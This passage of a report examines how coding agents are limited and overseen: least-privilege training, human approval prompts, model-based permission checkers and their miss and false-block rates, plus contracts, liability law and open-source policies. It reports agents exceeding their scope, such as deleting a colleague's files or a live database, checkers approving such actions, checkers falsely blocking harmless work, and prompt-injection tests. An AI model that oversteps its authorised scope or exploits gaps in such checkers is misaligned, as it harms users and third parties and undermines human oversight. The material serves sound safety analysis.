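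Some restraint still has to come from the model. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect access rules, supports using software to enforce refusals that a program can check, and leaves failures on authorised requests to model training.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to choose less powerful actions. They scored each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of risk: changing data, running programs, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting changes. Each task had its own limits on these scores. The excess authority in a run τ of task *x* is

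Δ(τ, *x*) = max(**z**<sub>τ</sub> − **z**<sub>req</sub>(*x*), 0)

**z**<sub>τ</sub> contains the highest score on each risk during the run, and **z**<sub>req</sub>(*x*) contains the scores sufficient for the task. The subtraction is done separately for each risk, and negative results count as zero. If the task is to read a bug report and suggest a repair, changing a file counts as excess. Training rewarded the model for finishing tasks and penalised excess, including attempts that the environment blocked.

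After training on 1,500 tasks, the model safely completed 98.48% of its runs on 500 new tasks, up from 64.36%. Runs with excess authority fell by less than four percentage points, from 4.56% to 0.79%, so most of the improvement came from the model learning to finish the tasks.

These figures also come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run reached 97.63% and the other two about 86%. All the tasks were synthetic, and the new ones used the same kind of environment as the training tasks.

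The restraint did not carry over to another test, ToolPrivBench, in which an agent can use a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. The trained model used more authority than necessary in 45.0% of cases, almost the same as the untrained model (45.2%). After 400 more training tasks, half of them modelled on that test, the figure fell to 38.1%, and an explicit instruction to use the least privilege reduced it to 26.7%. A model that still takes too much authority in more than a quarter of cases also needs enforced limits, and Tu and Tu present their training as an addition to permission checks and sandboxes.

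### Permissions that change with the task

Narrow permissions can prevent an agent from doing its job. An agent that may only read files can't fix a bug, and Davidovich and colleagues measured losses even under ordinary company restrictions. If the restrictions are too annoying, developers may turn them off. One study in Rashidi's survey reviewed 290 public reports of misuse and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted file access and constantly approving its actions.

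The objection applies most strongly to permissions that stay the same all day. The web shop's agent needs staging access during the rehearsal and production access during the repair, but never both at once. It can start with few rights, get more when a step requires them, and lose the extra rights when the step is over.

Xu's results suggest that an agent that acquires permissions one step at a time seldom ends up with broader permissions than one that plans everything in advance. In 98.8% to 99.5% of 23,448 workflows built from Google's tables, the step-by-step agent ended up with a smallest set of permissions sufficient for the whole job. These calculations assume that the agent asks for the right permission at each step.

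Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that changing permissions while programs are running makes protection much more complicated. Whether someone can open a file then depends on the current permissions and on whether that person can change them, or change who may change them. An agent that can approve its own requests for more access effectively has all the access it could request. Withdrawing a right can also do damage, for example if the agent loses production access halfway through repairing the orders.

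Leaving the choice of permissions to a model has drawbacks too. Tu and Tu cite the AuthBench test, in which leading models withheld access that a task needed and granted access it didn't need. In Xu's experiments, six leading models chose among sets of permissions that were each sufficient for the task. They nearly always picked a set that could not be narrowed further, but in 22.1% of 1,708 decisions another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request.

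## Checking each action before it runs

Any permission that lets the web shop's agent fix the incorrect order totals also lets it damage the real orders, so a person or a program has to check each change before it runs.

An approval lets the agent run one command now, on one table, while a standing permission also covers every later action that matches it, including those the developer will never see. The difference is easy to miss because an approval prompt may include a "don't ask again" option, which turns the approval into a standing permission. To let a blocked action through in Claude Code, a user has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history it will overwrite. According to Anthropic's documentation, this approval covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing one. Codex can send approval requests to a second model instead of a person,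 which OpenAI calls "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent gains no new access.

A developer who understands a command and approves it adds it to *A*, the set of authorised actions. If the developer clicks "yes" without reading it, the command still runs, but it's hard to say that anyone authorised its effects.

### How people answer prompts

For a long time Claude Code asked by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

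The approval rate alone doesn't show that, because most commands are harmless and even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which is stronger evidence, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Many users avoid the prompts altogether. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, often one broad enough to allow almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off.

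*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Still, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These self-reports probably overstate how careful people are.

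Reading an approval prompt carefully helps only if the prompt contains the relevant facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file damage and finds that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on files. Some reports involved both.

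### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic compared people with its permission checker, a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a human approver. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who were told they were joining a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

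Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
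| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both the checker and the testers, the testers would have added six catches to the checker's 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers in the study were not working on their own projects and had no customers to lose, so a developer guarding a real database may be more alert. Anthropic makes the checker and has an interest in the result. In its announcement, Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the checker would have blocked in the study. That number matters because a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

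The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that did damage on the scale of deleting production data. With the checker, 2.4% did. Because every session in the sample had already been flagged, these figures are not failure rates for ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode. If those working on production systems tended to keep manual approval, their sessions would contain more serious harm even if they reviewed every prompt well.

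Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the checker is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He is more worried about prompt injection. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with the checker on, but Willison wants more independent confirmation.

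### How the checker decides

Many actions never reach Claude Code's checker. The harness first applies the user's rules, then allows most reading and most edits inside the project folder, since the user can review those edits later in the project's history. The checker handles most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

It works in two stages. In the first, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking gives a one-word answer. If the answer is to allow, the action runs immediately. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning through it before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so only the few that look suspicious need the slower reasoning.

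The checker receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision. It also removes tool output, where an attacker's planted instructions would appear. The checker got worse at catching out-of-scope actions when Anthropic included both. When Anthropic removed the user's messages along with the explanations and tool output, the checker missed fewer out-of-scope actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

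Leaving out tool output makes some actions harder to check. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job without giving its ID, and the agent proposes cancelling job abc123, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

In March 2026 Anthropic published the checker's error rates on three sets of actions. A false block stops a harmless action, and a miss lets a dangerous or unauthorised one through.

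| | False blocks on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real out-of-scope actions | Misses on 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets more out-of-scope actions through. The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

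In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but treated something the user said as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request), for example, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The company tried to fix this by rewording the checker's instructions, but every change it found did more harm than good.

After a block, the agent gets a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A false block therefore tends to add one attempt rather than end the task. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 harmless actions has about a one in three chance of at least one false block.

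OpenAI's version for Codex reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative example of 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. In tests on invented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, the reviewer refused 90.3%. The authors warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

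### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

A checker's usefulness depends on its error rates and on how often agents attempt something dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. With Anthropic's March error rates, the checker would stop about eight of those 10 and also block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions.

| Who checks | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
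|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| People, at the testers' rate | 1.4 | 8.6 | Not known |

Most of the checker's blocks would be mistakes, even though it makes a mistake on only 0.4% of harmless actions. If *d* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are justified is

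*d*(1 − *m*) / [*d*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *d*)*f*]

With *d* = 0.001, *m* = 0.17 and *f* = 0.004, about 17% of blocks are justified, or eight in 48. If dangerous actions were ten times as common, the same checker would stop 83 of them and still block about 40 harmless actions, so two thirds of its blocks would be justified. A developer who sees mostly mistaken blocks may start to dismiss them, which would be another form of approval fatigue.

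In this example, a reviewer who refused only the 10 dangerous actions would approve 99.9% of the 10,000 prompts. Real users approve 97%, which would mean 300 refusals. If only 10 actions are dangerous, nearly all of those refusals are for some other reason.

### Rules that nobody stated

The checkers did much worse in an independent test in November 2026. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* describes the test, which covered Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each agent worked through 128 operations tasks, such as restarting services or deleting old files, and the researchers recorded every action it submitted to its checker. An action counted as out of scope if it affected anything outside the set of objects the benchmark's answer key allowed.

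The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions its agent proposed, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of authorised actions. Codex's and Qwen Code's checkers blocked a slightly larger share of authorised actions than of out-of-scope ones, so they showed no sign of being able to tell the two apart on these tasks.

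In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved the deletion. When the researchers added the ownership rule to the request, the checker blocked the same action.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule of this kind, which appeared in neither the request nor the agent's tool results. The researchers then resubmitted the recorded actions without running them, once with the original requests and once with the permitted scope written out.

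| Product | Approved during the tasks | Approved on resubmission, original request | Approved on resubmission, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Stating the scope also reduced false blocks, from between 10% and 42% to 2% or 3%. A stricter checker normally blocks more legitimate actions as well as more out-of-scope ones, so improvement on both measures suggests that the earlier errors came more from missing information than from leniency. The checkers were also inconsistent. Claude Code's checker reviewed the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and approved 13, 10 and then 16 of them.

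A stronger model didn't solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to one, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any second-stage questions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

More information about the targets didn't help on its own either. When the researchers ran nine models through a common procedure, the miss rate was 58% with the standard inputs and 62% when the models could also read tool output. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if there is a rule against deleting colleagues' files. With the rules stated, the miss rate was 9% without tool output and 2% with it. Tool output helped most with job cancellations, where the command often contains only a number. Anthropic's decision to withhold tool output from its checker therefore protects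 against planted instructions but makes the checker miss some actions aimed at the wrong target.

Some errors remained even when the checker interpreted the rules correctly. Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk. It still approved 16 of them, mostly because it assessed the possible damage as limited or reversible.

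The clearest gain was in the agents' own behavior. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Qu and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect when they put the limits in the prompt.

These miss rates don't describe ordinary use. The benchmark's requests are deliberately vague, and people could reasonably disagree about whether "delete the stale files" implies leaving a colleague's files alone, or whether a checker is at fault for approving something no one had prohibited. The researchers also took their scope statements from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a hurried developer's would not be.

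### Dangerous commands and other people's files

Anthropic's figure of 89% of bad actions blocked and the November study's figure of 54% approved by the same product's checker come from different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. The command planted in front of the testers was clearly dangerous from its text alone. A command to delete a colleague's experiment files looks like any other clean-up command, and is wrong only because of who owns the files.

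Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) created the benchmark that the November study used. Their April paper, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, reported that Claude Code let through 81% of the benchmark's out-of-scope actions, and attributed this to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction" of Anthropic's 17%. The rate was high partly because edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something, don't go to the checker. The checker also missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions that did reach it.

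| Test of Claude Code | What made the action wrong | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tester study, August | The command was clearly dangerous | 11% |
| Anthropic's 52 real cases, March | The agent went beyond what the user had approved | 17% |
| November study, original requests | Usually a limit that nobody had stated | 54% |
| November study, scope stated | The same actions, with the limits in the request | 8% |
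| Ji and colleagues, April | The agent exceeded a deliberately vague request | 81% |

The tests used different versions of the product, so small differences between the rows mean little. Overall, the checker does well when the danger is visible in the command or the limit is stated in the request, and badly when it needs information that is in neither.

Sometimes a command does what the user asked but also does something else. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases that Claude Code's checker allowed. In one, a user asked the agent to deploy a project with a particular tool, and the tool also replaced a source file with a comment. In the other, a routine database update also deleted three tables. The researchers' own checker uses a short report of the command's effects in a sandbox. It blocked both commands, the second because the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20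 kilobytes. The agent then did both jobs safely another way. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. Such a report could have exposed the effects of the test command in the Replit replication, provided the sandbox had a copy of the shared database.

### When to ask a person

In the November study, often only the user could have known the rule that an action broke. This is a good reason to involve people, since a person who is asked the right question may catch violations that no checker can.

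The prompt's contents make a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a limit the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and, several steps later, asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a bare prompt doesn't reveal the problem. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

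| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's limit and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

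Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. Stating that effect also requires software that can work it out, and the researchers' own monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user is entitled to accept an extra service. Most people, for instance, let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

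People in both studies did far better than Anthropic's testers, but their task was easier. Between a third and a half of the requests they judged were out of bounds, and they made no more than 18 decisions. The testers had to spot one bad command in a long series of ordinary ones, which is closer to what a developer does all day.

Checking every action carefully would also take too long. At the speeds in Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewing 10,000 prompts would take about 45 hours with the short description and 92 hours with the fullest one. A developer who gets that many prompts will skim them or turn them off.

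One compromise is to ask people only about important actions, though this may not be enough. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates reviewers who become more likely to approve with each prompt, and concludes that fewer prompts help only if the ones that remain are important. But in one of Yan's groups, a model handled eight routine actions and left ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. These users blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than users who decided on every action, although the day may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

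Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. For 114 of their 140 rules they chose "ask", which put off the decision, and they usually said yes when asked.

It also matters who decides which actions are important. If the checker alerts the user only to actions that look dangerous, the user will never hear about the colleague's files. A fixed rule can instead depend on what the action affects. By default, Claude Code's checker blocks the deletion of stored resources that the agent didn't create in the session, unless the user has named them. Users can also require a prompt for particular commands, such as those that deploy code, and leave the rest to the checker. These options are valuable because, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative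 to constant prompts in commercial agents is often a model reviewer that users have little or no control over.

Having a person review the actions the checker blocks could let most of the harmless ones run, but it could also let more dangerous ones through. In the example with 10 dangerous actions, the checker blocks 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones, and reviewing all 48 would take less than half an hour. If the reviewer did as well as Hossain and colleagues' best group, they would approve about 34 of the harmless actions and two of the dangerous ones. Because the checker had already missed two dangerous actions, four would run instead of two.

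Anthropic itself wrote in March that the checker was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When it made the checker the default in August, it still advised users to review important production changes themselves. The repair of the web shop's orders is such a change, and it is reasonable to ask a developer to make one careful decision about it.

For routine work, reviewing the plan before the agent starts may do more good than reviewing each command. Users push back on plans much more often than on single commands, and a developer who reads "delete the stale files for these tickets" in a plan can add "but only mine". In the November study, a sentence or two of that kind stopped every out-of-scope action, but those sentences came from an answer key. It remains to be tested whether developers would think of the right ones.

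## Who sets the limits and who answers for the damage

In autonomous coding, one person or company often sets a limit, another has the means to enforce it, and a third bears the loss if it fails. For example, a developer may add "but only mine" to a plan for deleting files. The company that runs the file server may be the only one able to enforce that limit, and if it fails, a colleague loses the files.

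| Party | What it controls | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the answers to approval prompts and the credentials within the agent's reach | Side effects that a prompt doesn't show, and everything a token can do |
| Employer | Which systems agents may work on, whose accounts they use and what review the work needs | What each developer approves or switches off |
| Maker of the coding tool | The harness, with its tools, default settings, prompts and sandbox | Which database is live, and company rules that nobody wrote down |
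| Model developer | Training, refusals and monitoring of the model's traffic | The customer's backups, network and full set of credentials |
| Cloud or database provider | The powers of each token, delays before deletion, and backups | What the user asked the agent to do |
| State | Legal duties, liability and sometimes the release of a model | Most failures, unless someone reports them |

One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic develops Claude and makes Claude Code. OpenAI was the model developer, the toolmaker and the user when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

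### One deleted database

At PocketOS, the founder Jer Crane was both user and employer. Cursor made the coding tool, Anthropic developed the model, and Railway hosted the database.

The agent was supposed to work only on staging. Crane could have enforced that limit by keeping the token out of the agent's reach, but he didn't know that the token could delete volumes. Cursor could have built its harness to stop before a deletion request like this one, and Anthropic could have trained the model to ask first, but neither company knew where PocketOS kept its live data. Railway could have worked out that a live service was using the volume, but not that the agent's task concerned only staging. If Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions had covered the agent's request, it would have protected the data without anyone needing to know either fact.

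The car rental companies, which had chosen neither the agent nor the hosting company, suffered much of the disruption. No state authority helped prevent the deletion or repair the damage.

### What users agree to

A customer who wants compensation from a provider usually has to start with the contract. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, in their February 2026 versions. The same basic arrangement applied throughout, with users getting rights in the code the tool produces and taking responsibility for checking it and for what happens when they use it.

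OpenAI and Anthropic each transfer to the user whatever rights they have in the output, "if any". If the law gives nobody copyright in a piece of AI-written code, the user receives no copyright in it.

Many of the documents also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal costs. The user usually makes this promise to the provider.

| Provider | What the terms provide |
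|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users own the output and must evaluate it. OpenAI indemnifies business customers for some claims about output, unless they disabled or ignored relevant safety features |
| Anthropic | Users get the output and use the service at their own risk. Anthropic's total liability is at most the amount paid or $100, whichever is greater |
| Replit | Users indemnify Replit for losses that result from their use of the platform |
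| Cursor | Users indemnify Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for claims over unauthorised use, broken laws or the content they submit |
| JetBrains | Users indemnify JetBrains for claims over their inputs and outputs |
| GitHub Copilot | Users must make sure that suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights |

Treude objects that these documents treat delegating work to an agent as ordinary tool use. Under them, a programmer whose agent works unattended all night is as responsible for the result as one who accepts a single suggested line, despite having had far less chance to check it. Anthropic's terms do address agents by covering "Actions" such as manipulating software, but the user bears the risk of those too.

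A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Cursor's terms can settle how Cursor and PocketOS split a loss, but they can't stop a rental company from suing either of them. Some national laws also override clauses that limit liability. The documents therefore show how providers would like to divide the losses, and a court might divide them differently.

### Records of who checked the code

If users are responsible for checking an agent's work, it should be possible to find out afterwards whether they did. In *Where Accountability Lives* (August 2026, revised September), Farrag and Saber looked for records that would show this. They studied the documentation of GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, along with 18 policy documents from seven providers. For each of nine steps, from assigning a task to deploying the result, they noted who may act, who acted, who must check,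 who bears the consequences and what record remains.

No record was found showing that a user had done the checking that the terms require. An approval on a pull request shows that an account with the right permission approved it, but not whether anyone read the code. By default, GitHub also requires a person to click a button before automated workflows run on the agent's pull request. This looks like a stronger safeguard, but a person can click the button without reading the code.

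The tools differ in who can approve pull requests. GitHub's agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and if a project requires approvals, the user who assigned the work can't give one. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the permission checker by default blocks merging a pull request that no human has approved, unless a person overrides it. Cursor offers a product that can approve pull requests below a risk level the customer chooses.

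Cursor's terms nevertheless make the user responsible for evaluating every suggestion. Farrag and Saber see no contradiction in this, since people can delegate a job and still answer for it. They object that the platform stores the same kind of approval whether a person or the product made the judgement, so an investigator could find the approval without knowing whether a human had considered the change.

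A separate clause in Cursor's terms, dated 13 August 2026, covers code that runs automatically without review, and it is the only clause in the collection that mentions autonomous execution. Users who switch this on accept the risk of outages and data loss and must arrange their own safeguards, testing and monitoring. GitHub's terms for individuals require them to review, test and validate output. The three documents Farrag and Saber found for its volume-licence customers contain no such express duty, though other law may still impose one.

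In Farrag and Saber's study, later readers checked eight claims that something was missing from the documentation, and refuted five. The missing record of users' checks is therefore best understood as a finding about only the pages collected. Documentation also describes how a product should work, and companies may keep better records of their own.

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose filling the gap with a signed record, which software would produce whenever an agent's work ends in a commit. The record would identify the sessions behind the commit, the model, the tools and an accountable owner. A check before production could then reject any commit without a valid record. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing code, and they describe a design without reporting how it performs in use.

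A signature shows that nobody has altered the record, but not that the reviewer named in it read anything, and naming a reviewer is optional. A record tied to commits also wouldn't have covered the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent sent a request straight to Railway and committed nothing. The design allows records of other kinds of work, such as a support case, so a company could extend it to database changes.

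### How Singapore divides the duties

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government institutes and universities. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide the duty of least privilege among three parties. The last column applies each party's duty to the web shop.

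| Party | Duty | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developers | Limit permissions to the current task, and check tool access before an action runs | The harness offers only staging tools during the rehearsal |
| Deployers | Fit the limits to their own systems, and require fresh authorisation for actions outside them | The shop requires approval before the agent gets production access |
| Cloud platforms | Provide isolated environments with restricted file and network access | The host provides an environment with no route to production |

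Whoever controls the product that the user works with should enforce the isolation. If that isn't the agent's developer, the duty falls to the deployer and the cloud platform. Responsibility is clear when the agent runs on its developer's servers. It is debatable when the agent runs on an employee's laptop, because the developer controls the program and the employer controls the machine.

The report deals directly with the token at PocketOS under the heading of traceable identity, rather than in any of the three duties. It calls for cloud platforms to tie credentials to a particular environment so that they don't work anywhere else. An agent in Cursor couldn't have used a token that worked only from the system that managed PocketOS's web addresses.

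Singapore's infocomm and media authority, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations that deploy agents should give each one its own identity and only the tools and data it needs. A person should approve irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, and the organisation should regularly audit whether these approvals still work. Senior managers should decide what agents may be used for, product teams should build and test them, security teams should set the basic protections, and users should follow the rules and report problems.

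The framework also recommends that no user be able to give an agent more authority than the user has. That would help with the trainee who asks the web shop's shared agent to alter an order. It would not have helped PocketOS, because Crane was entitled to delete his own database. Requiring approval for permanent deletions might have helped, provided the approval prompt showed what the volume contained.

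IMDA advises deployers to settle in their contracts what each supplier must do about security, performance and data. Where gaps remain, it advises them to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable, choose another product or give the agent less to do. A small company that has to accept a provider's standard terms realistically has only those last three options.

Neither Singapore document creates a legal duty. Bengio and colleagues write that least privilege is "not yet an enforceable regulation", but regard it as a security baseline. According to Conventus Law, compliance with the January framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A court deciding whether a company was careless might still compare its conduct with such guidance.

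### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

Under product liability, a manufacturer must pay for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this to software, whether it runs on the customer's device or online. It treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. The rules apply to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026.

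An EU directive sets out what national laws must achieve, but one private party generally can't sue another under a directive alone. So much depends on national legislation, which is late. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that on 4 December, five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament.

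Existing products stay under the old rules at first, but a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). This matters for coding tools because their makers change them constantly.

The directive would do little for the victims of a deletion like the one at PocketOS, even if it happened in the EU. According to the European Parliament's summary, only natural persons can claim compensation, which excludes PocketOS and any rental company that is a corporation. The directive also doesn't cover the loss of data that people use professionally, even if they also use it privately. A traveller who lost only money because of a missing booking couldn't claim either, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

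Someone who asks an agent to tidy a home computer is in a better position. If a defective tool destroys family photos, the owner can claim the cost of restoring them, though there may be no financial loss to claim if a free backup exists. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that companies selling agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. It notes that JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the client.

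The injured person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. A court can presume either point if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It can also order the company to disclose evidence, so logs of what an agent did could become important. Manufacturers in many countries will have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A toolmaker would struggle to use that defence when an agent deletes the wrong data, because so many public reports have shown that agents sometimes do this.

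The rules also apply to programs that agents write. Januschewsky builds software with Claude Code and plans to let other people test an app, RockerMail, in December. Someone who supplies such an app commercially is its manufacturer, even if a model wrote every line. The directive treats source code alone as information, not as a product, so someone injured by the app may struggle to hold the model's developer liable for the code. No court has decided such a case yet.

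### Duties to report and powers over models

A duty to report can limit damage by warning others, whereas compensation comes only afterward. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires makers of software and connected devices to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents affecting the products' security. Under the Act's text, this duty starts on 11 September 2026. The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72.

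An attack on a flaw in a coding tool could trigger this duty, but an agent that uses a valid token to delete the wrong database normally would not trigger it, because nobody has exploited a flaw. The duty also does not cover flaws that a company's agents find in someone else's system, so an equivalent law in Australia would not by itself have required OpenAI to warn Services Australia sooner.

California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the loss of a company's database would not qualify. It doesn't set permissions for coding agents.

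The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, but Farrag and Saber point out that nothing in its classification puts coding agents in that class.

A government can also restrict the model itself, as the US did with its export controls on Claude Fable 5. Companies whose agents ran on Fable lost access to it, however carefully they had set the agents' permissions. A government can use this power to keep a dangerous model away from everyone for a time, but not to control which database an agent may change once the model is available.

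### Open-source projects

Volunteers write much of the software that companies build on. The new directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. If the web shop's supplier builds a faulty package of this kind into a product it sells, an injured person can claim from the supplier but not from the volunteers who wrote the package.

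The volunteers still have to decide which contributions to accept, and projects have made different choices. In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, voted to forbid contributions made with AI tools over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. In June 2025 the QEMU project, which develops a program that imitates computer hardware, adopted a policy of declining AI-generated code. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the project considered the legal status of AI output too uncertain for them to do so.

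Fedora, another version of Linux, decided in October 2025 to accept AI-assisted work. Contributors take full responsibility for what they submit and must disclose the use of AI when a significant part of the work comes unchanged from a tool. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, also use a label for AI-assisted contributions. Their guidelines forbid AI tools from adding the line that certifies a contribution's origin, because only a person can legally certify it.

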